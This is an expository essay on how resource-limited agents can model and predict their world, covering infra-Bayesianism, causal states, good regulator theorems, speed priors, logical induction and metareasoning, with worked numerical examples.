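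An infra-Bayesian agent can plan for the worst case without being paralysed by remote dangers, such as having a stroke in the next few seconds. It can start with many sets of probability distributions and learn which ones fit its experience. If it learns a set that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, it can plan using that limit and assume the worst only about what the set leaves uncertain.

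Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove results about how fast such an agent can learn. They define regret as how far the agent's total reward over T rounds falls short of getting the best guaranteed reward in every round. In two kinds of problem, they show that regret need not grow faster than about √T. At that rate, an agent that plays 100 times as long has about ten times the regret, or a tenth as much per round. The environment only has to stay within one of the sets, not match a hypothesis exactly. If it stays within several, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees, or better. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, which is a serious drawback in a theory for agents that are smaller than their world.

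Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on another pair of slot machines. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed nothing about how common risky worlds were. The table gives each agent's median regret, measured here against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

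| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian with the correct share | Bayesian who expected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster when the Bayesian's assumption was badly wrong, but its caution reduced its reward in worlds that were mostly safe. The results imply that each use of the dangerous machine in a risky world loses 9.6 in reward on average, while avoiding it in a safe world loses 0.4. A Bayesian who knew which machine paid out more often would also avoid the dangerous one if they thought more than 4% of worlds were risky. So the experiment is better evidence against confident wrong assumptions than against Bayesian agents in general.

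### How much does a predictor have to remember?

An agent that has a good model still has to decide which of its observations to remember. It can forget the difference between two pasts if they lead to the same forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, make this precise by grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$x\sim x'\quad\text{if}\quad P(\text{future}\mid x)=P(\text{future}\mid x')$$

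A causal state is a group of pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Forecasts based on the current causal state are as good as forecasts based on the entire past. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, this holds under any reasonable scoring rule. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, causal states are also the coarsest grouping that allows forecasts this good. Their entropy therefore measures how much information about the past the best forecasts require.

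Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, illustrate this with the golden mean process, a sequence in which 0 is always followed by 1, and 1 is followed by either symbol equally often. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. Every 0 comes after a 1, and half of all 1s lead to a 0, so there are half as many 0s as 1s. The last symbol is therefore 1 two thirds of the time, and remembering it takes

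$$-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13\approx 0.918\ \text{bits}$$

Only 0.252 bits of this memory are information about the future. Without the memory, the next symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits. With it, the next symbol is certain after a 0 and has an entropy of one bit after a 1, which averages 0.667 bits. The predictor can't store just the 0.252 useful bits without making worse forecasts, because it needs to know at every step whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1. The next symbol often doesn't reveal which it was, since a 1 can follow either. By the thermodynamic bound of Still and colleagues, holding the other 0.667 bits wastes at least 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at room temperature.

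The table compares four processes, with all quantities in bits. In the even process, 1s come only in runs of even length, and after an even number of 1s the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Process | Memory needed | Information about the future | Uncertainty left in each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that gives 1 two thirds of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 0 and 1 alternating | 1 | 1 | 0 |
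| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.667 |

The coin, the golden mean process and the even process all produce 1s two thirds of the time, so a predictor can't tell from the proportion of 1s how much it needs to remember. For the even process, storing recent observations can be a poor use of memory. An agent that records only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even always makes the best possible forecast, while one that keeps the last 20 symbols can't do so when all 20 are 1s.

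Causal states can still be too many to store, and some processes have infinitely many. An agent with less memory has to accept worse forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield credit Dennett with noticing that some patterns allow a predictor to be much simpler and only slightly less accurate. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, turns this exchange into a calculation. It chooses the memory that minimises

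$$I(\text{past};\text{memory})-\beta\,I(\text{memory};\text{future})$$

where I is mutual information and β is the number of bits of memory that one bit of information about the future is worth. If β is very large, the memory keeps everything useful for prediction and the result is the causal states. If β is small enough, the best memory is empty.

In the golden mean process, suppose a predictor notices only half of the 0s and records the rest as 1s. Its memory then holds 0.317 bits about the last symbol, about a third as much as a memory without errors, but it keeps 0.109 bits about the future, 43% of the original 0.252. If it instead records half of the 1s as 0s, its memory holds 0.252 bits about the last symbol but only 0.044 bits about the future. So it matters which errors a small memory makes. A single predictor would still need one physical bit to hold either memory, but an agent that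 tracks many such processes could save space by compressing its memories together.

### How the range of tasks fixes the model

The information bottleneck treats all information about the future as equally valuable, but an agent usually needs only what affects its decisions. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", where a regulator is anything meant to control an outcome, such as a thermostat. Their theorem is weaker than the title. It shows, roughly, that the best regulator without needless complexity always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state meets this condition, though few people would call it a model.

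John Wentworth proposed a stronger version in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). An agent makes observations, stores something about them in memory and only later learns its task, which it must then do using that memory. Suppose that for any two different probability distributions over the system's states, some task has no action that is best under both. Then the smallest memory that allows the best action in every task must contain the agent's full probability distribution over those states, given what it observed.

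Someone who only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow can store a single bit, such as whether the chance of rain is above 30%. If they might also have to accept or refuse a bet on rain at any odds, they need the exact probability, because any two probabilities lead to different decisions at some odds. An agent that knows which tasks it will face can therefore use a much smaller model than one that might face any task. Wentworth's theorem is about ideal agents, whereas a real agent can use less memory and make slightly worse decisions, or store things it never uses.

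Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a related result in 2025 for agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most

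$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a lever opens a door 60% of the time, we can tell the agent to pull it 100 times and let it choose between two goals, opening the door at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 40 and "at most k" when k is 80, and will switch when k is close to 60. If the probability p that the door opens is one half and δ is 0.1, the estimate of p is off by at most about 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 0.75 points for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also show that we can't estimate p this way from agents that only pursue goals one step ahead.

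They conclude that general agents must contain a world-model, but extracting a model from an agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the agent stores one. We could fill in a multiplication table with a calculator that stores no such table. The assumptions are also demanding for an embedded agent, which never sees the full state of its world and can't come close to the best possible performance on every goal. The theorem may be more useful as a guide to how detailed a model an agent needs. If the agent's goals never involve the lever, the argument doesn't show that it needs to know how often the lever works.

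### Which summaries survive at a distance?

An agent that doesn't know its future tasks can still expect some information to be nearly useless for distant forecasts. In the golden mean process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s, the next symbol has a 100% chance of being 1 after a 0 and a 50% chance after a 1. This difference halves with each further step, and ten steps ahead it is less than 0.1 percentage points. At that distance, an agent that has forgotten the last symbol and remembers only that two thirds of symbols are 1s forecasts almost as well. If 0 and 1 strictly alternate, however, the agent needs to remember the last symbol, because it determines all later ones.

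Wentworth proved in 2021 that, in a long chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, the only information that survives indefinitely is information that the variables eventually pass on without loss. For example, the total energy of an isolated gas survives, but the positions of its individual molecules soon stop being useful for prediction.

Wentworth and David Lorell later defined natural latents, which are summaries that different agents should be able to agree on. Once an agent knows a system's natural latent, the system's parts must give no further information about one another, and the agent must be able to work out the latent even if any one part is missing. Both conditions can hold approximately. For example, the bias of a bent coin is a natural latent for 1,000 tosses. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, and 999 of them are almost as good for estimating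 it as all 1,000. Two people who each saw a different half of the tosses would usually agree on the bias to within a few percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, as long as agents agree about the probabilities of what they can observe, an agent can work out the natural latent from any summary that makes the parts independent.

Whether the number of heads is odd or even isn't a natural latent, because one missing toss makes it impossible to know. An agent may still need such facts. In the even process, for example, the best forecast depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, and an agent that misses a single symbol can lose track of this. Natural latents are good candidates for a small model to include, but they don't cover everything that helps with prediction.

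A coarse model can be exactly right at its own level, as with some coarse-grained cellular automata, but most high-level models are approximations. People, for example, think about tables and chairs rather than atoms. Demski and Garrabrant note that limited processing power forces agents to rely mainly on their less accurate models and switch to better ones when needed. Standard probability theory doesn't explain well when to switch. Models at different levels can also contradict each other, which might be a harmless result of approximation or a sign that one of them is seriously wrong. An agent may even find that something it values doesn't appear in its better model.

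### Learning that never finishes

An agent whose model can't cover the whole world at once can keep changing what the model covers. The big world hypothesis (Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, 2024) is the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. If so, an agent may have too little capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and may do better by continually adapting to its current situation.

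This can be true even if the world never changes. Suppose it rains on 90% of days on one side of a mountain and 10% on the other. A traveller alternates between the sides, spending 100 days on each, and can remember only one estimate of the chance of rain. The best fixed estimate is 50%, which has a log loss of one bit per day, or 100 bits per stay. If the traveller starts a new estimate with Laplace's rule after each crossing, the average loss is less than 54 bits per stay, including the loss while relearning. With room for two estimates, one for each side, the traveller could eventually stop learning.

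Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective, which they call interactivity, that rewards an agent for continually adapting. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence of behaviour. An agent's interactivity over its next T steps is

$$K(\text{next } T \text{ steps})-K(\text{next } T \text{ steps}\mid\text{past})$$

An agent scores close to zero if it always does the same thing, because a short program can produce its behaviour, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score highly, an agent has to behave in complex ways that its past makes predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its highest possible score, and that more capacity allows a higher score.

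They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. No program can compute K in general, so they estimate interactivity by comparing the errors of two copies of the agent's predictor, one that keeps learning and one that is frozen. If the predictor stops learning, both copies make the same errors and the estimate is zero. This part of the result follows from how they measure interactivity, so it doesn't show that an agent with some other goal must keep learning.

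Lewandowski and colleagues then tested which neural networks could keep interactivity high. They compared deep linear networks, whose layers only add and multiply by fixed weights, with ReLU networks, which also replace negative numbers with zero between layers. The linear networks sustained interactivity through actions that followed a slowly changing wave. Making them wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped much more. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable pattern.

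The agents had no outside world to predict, because each observed only its own previous action. The networks had at most four layers, and the agents planned only ten steps ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that their training method can be unstable in deep networks, which might explain part of the difference. The predictor was linear in every case, which may also have favoured linear networks. Before any rescaling of its output, a deep linear network can represent only what a single linear layer can, so its success at this task gives little reason to expect it to model a complicated world well.

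## How can an agent predict what it has no time to compute?

A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of π in under a second. But someone who has to bet on the digit before computing it can do no better than give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. This is a case of logical uncertainty, because the digit follows from the definition of π, which the bettor already knows.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. Suppose a computer runs a program we know. If the program's input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, our uncertainty about the output is empirical, and we have to look at the coin to resolve it. If the program works out whether that digit of π is odd or even, our uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it by thinking alone. Forecasts usually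 involve both kinds. Someone watching Conway's Game of Life may not see every cell, and may also lack the time to work out what the visible cells will do.

Even when the facts are fixed, some probabilities for them are better than others. A forecaster who gives 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π has a log loss of 3.32 bits per digit. One who gives 91% to a single value each time, and 1% to each of the other nine, will favour the correct value about a tenth of the time and have an average log loss of 5.99 bits per digit.

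Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 10%. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, this is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that is certain of "1 + 1 = 2" must then be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent must give 7 a probability of zero. The only permitted probabilities are therefore one and zero, and the agent can't tell which is correct without calculating the digit.

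The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950, and he later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates an agent makes in limited time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's observation that such estimates can't obey the standard axioms of probability.

A common argument for obeying those axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The 10% is irrational by this standard, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can offer bets that the forecaster is certain to lose. But only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every such loss. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the weaker requirement that an agent respect an implication only once it has proved it. This doesn't specify what the agent should believe before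 it has a proof. That same year, Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would take into account the time and effort that thinking takes.

### Charging for running time

An agent can take account of that cost by preferring hypotheses that are quick to compute. Solomonoff's predictor ignores running time, so a 100-bit program that runs for a trillion years counts as much as a 100-bit program that finishes at once. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

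$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to produce the data x. Adding one bit to the program counts as much as doubling its running time. The table compares a short, slow program with a longer, faster one that produces the same data.

| | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 130 bits |
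| Running time | 2⁶⁰ steps | 2²⁰ steps |
| Time at a billion steps per second | 37 years | 1 millisecond |
| Weight in Solomonoff's predictor | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ |
| Levin's cost | 160 | 150 |

Solomonoff's predictor gives the short program about a billion times as much weight as the long one, but the long program scores lower on Levin's measure, which counts running time as well as length.

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, so trying each of them for 2⁶⁰ steps takes 2¹⁶⁰ steps. In phase i of Levin's search method, each program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is its length in bits, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The long program finishes in phase 150 and the short one in phase 160, after about a thousand times as much work.

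The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this search to define a prior. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objects that Solomonoff's predictor gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Under his speed prior, all the data that take more than about n steps to compute have a total weight of about 1/n.

His earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a procedure for drawing data from this prior. It starts with tossing a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the budget is 2^i steps, so the chance of getting at least 1,024 steps is one in 512, and the chance of getting at least a million or so is about one in 500,000. The next step is to run a program whose bits are also coin tosses, halving the remaining budget each time the program reads another bit.

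Schmidhuber justified the speed prior, which treats data that take longer to compute as less likely, by suggesting that our universe might be the output of a program run by someone with limited computing resources. He concluded that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, probably come from a short, fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. He accepted that there was no evidence for this, and suggested that nobody had looked systematically. An agent can adopt the speed prior for the more modest reason that it can't use a hypothesis it has no time to run.

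### How well do speed priors predict?

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to work out how well predictors based on speed priors perform and how long they take to run. They also introduced a variant that follows Levin's measure more directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers every program p that produces x. In Schmidhuber's prior the numerator is 2^(−2|p|), up to a constant factor, because a longer program is less likely to come up and also uses more of its budget being read. This can reverse the ranking of two programs. In the example, the variant gives the fast program about a thousand times the weight of the slow one, but Schmidhuber's prior gives the slow program about a million times the weight of the fast one. A program's length stays fixed while its running time grows with the data,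 so with enough data, programs whose running times grow faster lose almost all their influence under both priors.

Suppose a 100-bit program produces a sequence, taking n³ steps for the first n bits. The variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n³, so its total log loss is at most 100 + 3 log₂ n bits. For the first million bits, this comes to 160. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit of loss, so the variant makes at most 160 errors in a million predictions. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 100, so the time penalty adds at most 60 to the limit in this example.

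| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in n predictions, if a program produces the sequence in polynomial time | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss if the sequence is random but a program can estimate its probabilities in polynomial time | unknown | at most of order √(n log n) |
| Time enough to compute the prior for any n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
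| Time enough if a program produces the sequence in polynomial time | polynomial in n | exponential in n |

Filan and colleagues prove, with an argument like Putnam's, that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time for every sequence. If a program could compute the prior in polynomial time, another could use it to produce, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor should make only about log n errors in the first n bits of such a sequence, but it would get all n wrong, which is a contradiction.

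The most encouraging entry in the table is the polynomial time for Schmidhuber's prior when the sequence is quick to produce. But that time includes a constant factor of 2^(2|p|), because the search also has to run all the other short programs. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10⁶⁰. So although the speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, no agent could use them.

An agent could instead set a time limit before it starts. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1989 that, for suitable limits on running time and program length, a polynomial-time predictor can learn every sequence whose probabilities can be computed within those limits. The agent has no guarantee for sequences whose probabilities take longer to compute.

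### What looks random to a limited observer

Levin's measure counts the time to run a program but not the time to find it, which can be vastly longer. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long output that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. Anyone who knows the seed can predict every bit, so the output's value under Levin's measure is perhaps a few thousand bits, but an agent without the seed can do little better than guess.

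Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two measures of information for observers with limited time. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can use. The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable. The output of the pseudorandom generator has an ordinary entropy of 256 bits, but for a polynomial-time observer its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is very small, because such an observer can learn almost nothing from it. The proof assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers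 believe but nobody has proved.

With more time to compute, an observer can find structure in data that would otherwise look random. An observer with too little time to calculate π can only predict its first million binary digits as if they were coin tosses, for a total loss of a million bits. Given enough time, the observer might reproduce them all with no loss by running a program of a few hundred bits.

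In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time needs only the rules and the starting pattern to predict what happens. An observer with less time does better by learning which kinds of objects appear and how they move. Finzi and colleagues point out that this second observer may learn more structure than the program that generated the data contains. So a small agent may need a larger model because it has less time, which is a problem if it also has little memory.

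One can estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and adding up how far the loss stays above its final level during training. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls much, and for very repetitive data, because the loss falls almost at once. It also depends on the networks and the training method. The definition of epiplexity handles the unknown seed by averaging over all possible seeds, but like Levin's measure, it doesn't count the time an observer would need to find the best program.

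### Beliefs as market prices

Agents also need probabilities for statements, such as "this program will output 0" or an unproved conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, a method that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day.

The method assumes a slow process that proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have proved every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to give sensible probabilities to statements before this process reaches them.

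Each probability is a price in an imaginary market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The agent has to buy and sell shares at its own prices. It trades with "traders", which are strategies for choosing what to buy and sell each day based on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be computed in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

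Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader could have lost at most $50 by then. After that, it gains 50 cents every day, so its total profit grows without limit.

Traders may also hold shares in statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares in every "plausible world", meaning every way of assigning true or false to statements that fits the theorems proved so far and the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed amount in any plausible world. An agent is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

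*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only when someone proves a statement, where a statement would be worthless if neither it nor its negation had a proof. In a logical inductor's market, a trader can profit from such statements. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either one. A trader who buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5. Once that proof is found, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the agent can't keep offering those prices.

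Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce prices that meet the criterion. They require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders to a single combined trader and finds prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

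### Believing a theorem before the proof arrives

Suppose an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which may be very hard to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if P_n(φ_n) is the price of the nth theorem on day n, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\varphi_n)=1$$

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though there is no general proof that it does. We can prove the claim for any particular input n by running the program, but that might take 10ⁿ days. The logical inductor learns to price the claim for input n close to $1 by day n, long before the run would finish.

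To see why, suppose the price on day n kept falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, make at least ten cents and buy again. It would never risk more than a dollar, but its total profit would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

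The criterion also justifies the 10% probability for distant digits of π. If the digits at positions 10ⁿ look random to every efficient strategy, the price on day n of "digit 10ⁿ is a 7" approaches ten cents as n grows. A logical inductor can also learn that "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" exclude each other, and keep their total probability at or below about 1 before anyone has run the program.

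All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the prices on finitely many days can't stop a market from being a logical inductor. A logical inductor's prices could therefore be absurd for the first million days. An agent with a deadline on day 1,000 can't conclude anything from these guarantees about how good its forecasts are.

Learning may also be very slow, because a trader can't collect its profit until a claim is proved. If the nth proof takes 10ⁿ days, the trader that buys one share at a time might buy on day 1 and collect on about day 10. If it then bought the 10th claim, it would wait until about day 10¹⁰. A cleverer trader could profit faster, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own convergence bounds as poor and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human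 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

The logical inductor learns to predict that the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 each time, but even in the long run it does not become certain that this holds for every input. No computable method can guarantee certainty about all true generalisations while keeping its beliefs consistent in the limit.

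### Testing strategies instead of beliefs

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions or decide which statements are worth thinking about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar criterion to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems, and each hypothesis specifies which option to take and how much reward to expect. To count as rational, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

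Suppose that each day the agent can take either 40 cents or a ticket worth $1 if a very distant digit of π is less than five. Two hypotheses recommend the ticket, but one predicts an average payoff of 50 cents and the other predicts 90. If the digits behave like random ones, the tickets pay 50 cents on average. The agent will find that the first prediction is accurate and the second is too high, so it will usually take the ticket. It never has to calculate a digit or hold consistent beliefs about arithmetic.

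The tests need not do much harm in the long run. If the agent tests a bad hypothesis on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it will run only 20 tests in the first million days. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent with limited computing power can meet their criterion. But the theory suits problems in which mistakes are minor and the agent can try again. A pedestrian who tests the hypothesis that it is safe to ignore cars could be killed on the first try.

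### Who could run these theories?

A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objected that theories of this kind judge agents from outside the universe. The theories recommend, roughly, that an agent search all the strategies it could run and follow whichever does best, or a weighted average of the best. But the agent usually can't run this rule itself. Solomonoff's predictor, for example, is uncomputable, and the logical induction algorithm needs more than polynomial time to compete with polynomial-time traders.

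According to the commenter who raised the objection, such a theory can't help anyone design an agent. If averaging over several models is a good idea and an agent has the resources to do it, some strategy in S already does it. The theory describes only the extra benefit of averaging on a scale that no agent could manage. Calling a good agent an approximation of R doesn't help either. A skilled chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but the player doesn't choose moves that way.

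One reply, also using chess, argued that an ideal method nobody can run had led to a useful one. Minimax search plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but this takes far too long. A program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays rather well. Another commenter argued that engineers often begin with an ideal solution and add assumptions until it is fast enough, so the assumptions are the first thing to check when the result fails. The commenter added that a planner doesn't always have to work quickly, since a computer can spend all night planning the next morning's mail truck routes.

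The original commenter replied that the same ideal has many approximations, and knowing the ideal isn't enough to tell which of them work when cut short. The commenter's example was π, which is the sum of many infinite series. Ten terms of Leibniz's series give 3.04, while ten terms of one that Ramanujan found give about 80 correct digits. Both series have the same limit, so the limit can't explain why one is so much better. Similarly, minimax doesn't explain why searching a few moves ahead works in chess.

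This seems right about Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction as they stand, but an agent can run a smaller version of R. Suppose it has one second for each forecast. It could run 100 predictors for ten milliseconds each and combine them as a Bayesian mixture with equal starting weights. After any number of forecasts, its total log loss would exceed that of the best of the 100 by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Most other practical strategies have no such guarantee. But the agent couldn't include any predictor that needs more than ten milliseconds. It could instead run ten predictors for 100 milliseconds each, which would give it fewer to combine but let each do ten times as much work.

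## When should an agent stop predicting and act?

An agent usually has to choose how long to spend on each forecast. More thinking may improve the forecast but leaves less time to act on it. The simplest version of this choice is a guessing game in which every piece of evidence takes the same amount of time to gather.

### Tossing a coin until the answer is clear enough

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both seem equally likely to an agent beforehand. The agent earns a reward of 1 for naming which kind of coin it is. It can toss the coin as many times as it likes before answering, but each toss subtracts a little from what it earns. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for such problems, in which the agent keeps tossing until the evidence is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of tosses in advance.

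Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so again only the lead of one side over the other matters. If the agent stops when either side leads by k, the odds that it is right are 1.5^k to 1, so its chance of error is

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{1+1.5^{k}}$$

On average, each toss moves the lead 0.2 towards the correct side, since that side comes up 60% of the time and the other 40%. When the agent stops, the correct side is either ahead by k or, if the agent is wrong, behind by k. Its average lead is therefore k(1 − 2 × error), and dividing this by 0.2 gives the average number of tosses. The last two columns of the table show the average reward after a deduction for the tosses.

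| Lead needed, k | Error | Average tosses | Net reward at 0.01 per toss | Net reward at 0.001 per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.590 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 31% | 3.8 | 0.654 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 16% | 13 | 0.701 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 12% | 19 | 0.692 | 0.864 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 48 | 0.500 | 0.935 |
| 11 | 1.1% | 54 | 0.451 | 0.935 |

If each toss costs 0.01, the agent does best by stopping at a lead of four, even though it will be wrong 16% of the time. If it waits for a lead of ten, it will almost always be right, but after the cost of the tosses it does no better than if it had guessed without tossing. If each toss costs 0.001, the best lead is 11, though ten is almost as good. If a toss costs more than 0.1, the agent should guess at once, because the first toss raises its chance of being right only from 50% to 60%.

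An agent that fixed the number of tosses in advance would need about 110 to reduce its error to 1.7%, while Wald's test needs 48 on average. Wald's test saves tosses by stopping early when the evidence is clear. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer tosses on average.

All this assumes realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If the coin is actually fair, an agent waiting for a lead of 11 will toss it 121 times on average and end up 99% sure of a false hypothesis.

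### What is a thought worth?

An agent can treat steps of thinking in the same way as tosses. Deciding what to think about and for how long is called metareasoning. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat each computation as an action, which is worth taking only if it improves the agent's choice by more than the delay costs. Let u(a) be the agent's present estimate of how good action a is, and u′(a) its estimate after the computation. The value of the computation is then

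$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a u'(a)\big]-\max_a u(a)-\text{cost of delay}$$

If the agent would choose the same action whatever the computation's result, the first two terms are equal, so the computation has no value, even if it makes a forecast much more accurate. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, lists this as one of two kinds of computation to avoid. The other is computation that takes more time than the gain justifies.

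*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites. It might find gold at site A, silver at B or copper at C. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1 because it saves the cost of digging.

| Site | Value of the metal | Chance that it is there | Time to test | Accuracy of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
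| A (gold) | 5 | 1/8 | 2 | 14/15 |
| B (silver) | 3 | 1/2 | 3 | always right |
| C (copper) | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | always right |

Without tests, the robot should dig at B, which is worth 1.5 on average. If it has five units of time for tests, it should test B first. If it finds silver, it should test A next, because a positive result would raise the average value of digging there to 3.33 and change its choice. Testing C would be pointless, because the robot would dig for silver whether or not it found copper. If there is no silver at B, it should test C. This plan raises the average value of its final choice from 1.5 to 2.28. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the tests could also be steps of computation.

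An agent that considers only one step at a time can stop too early. Suppose heads lead by one in the coin game. After the next toss, heads will either lead by two or be level with tails, and neither result gives the agent a reason to switch to the other answer. That toss is worth nothing by the formula, so the agent stops. At 0.01 per toss, it earns 0.59 on average instead of the 0.70 it would earn by waiting for a lead of four. An agent that considered two tosses together would continue, because they raise its chance of being right from 60% to 64.8%. This gain is worth 0.048, which is more than the 0.02 the tosses cost.

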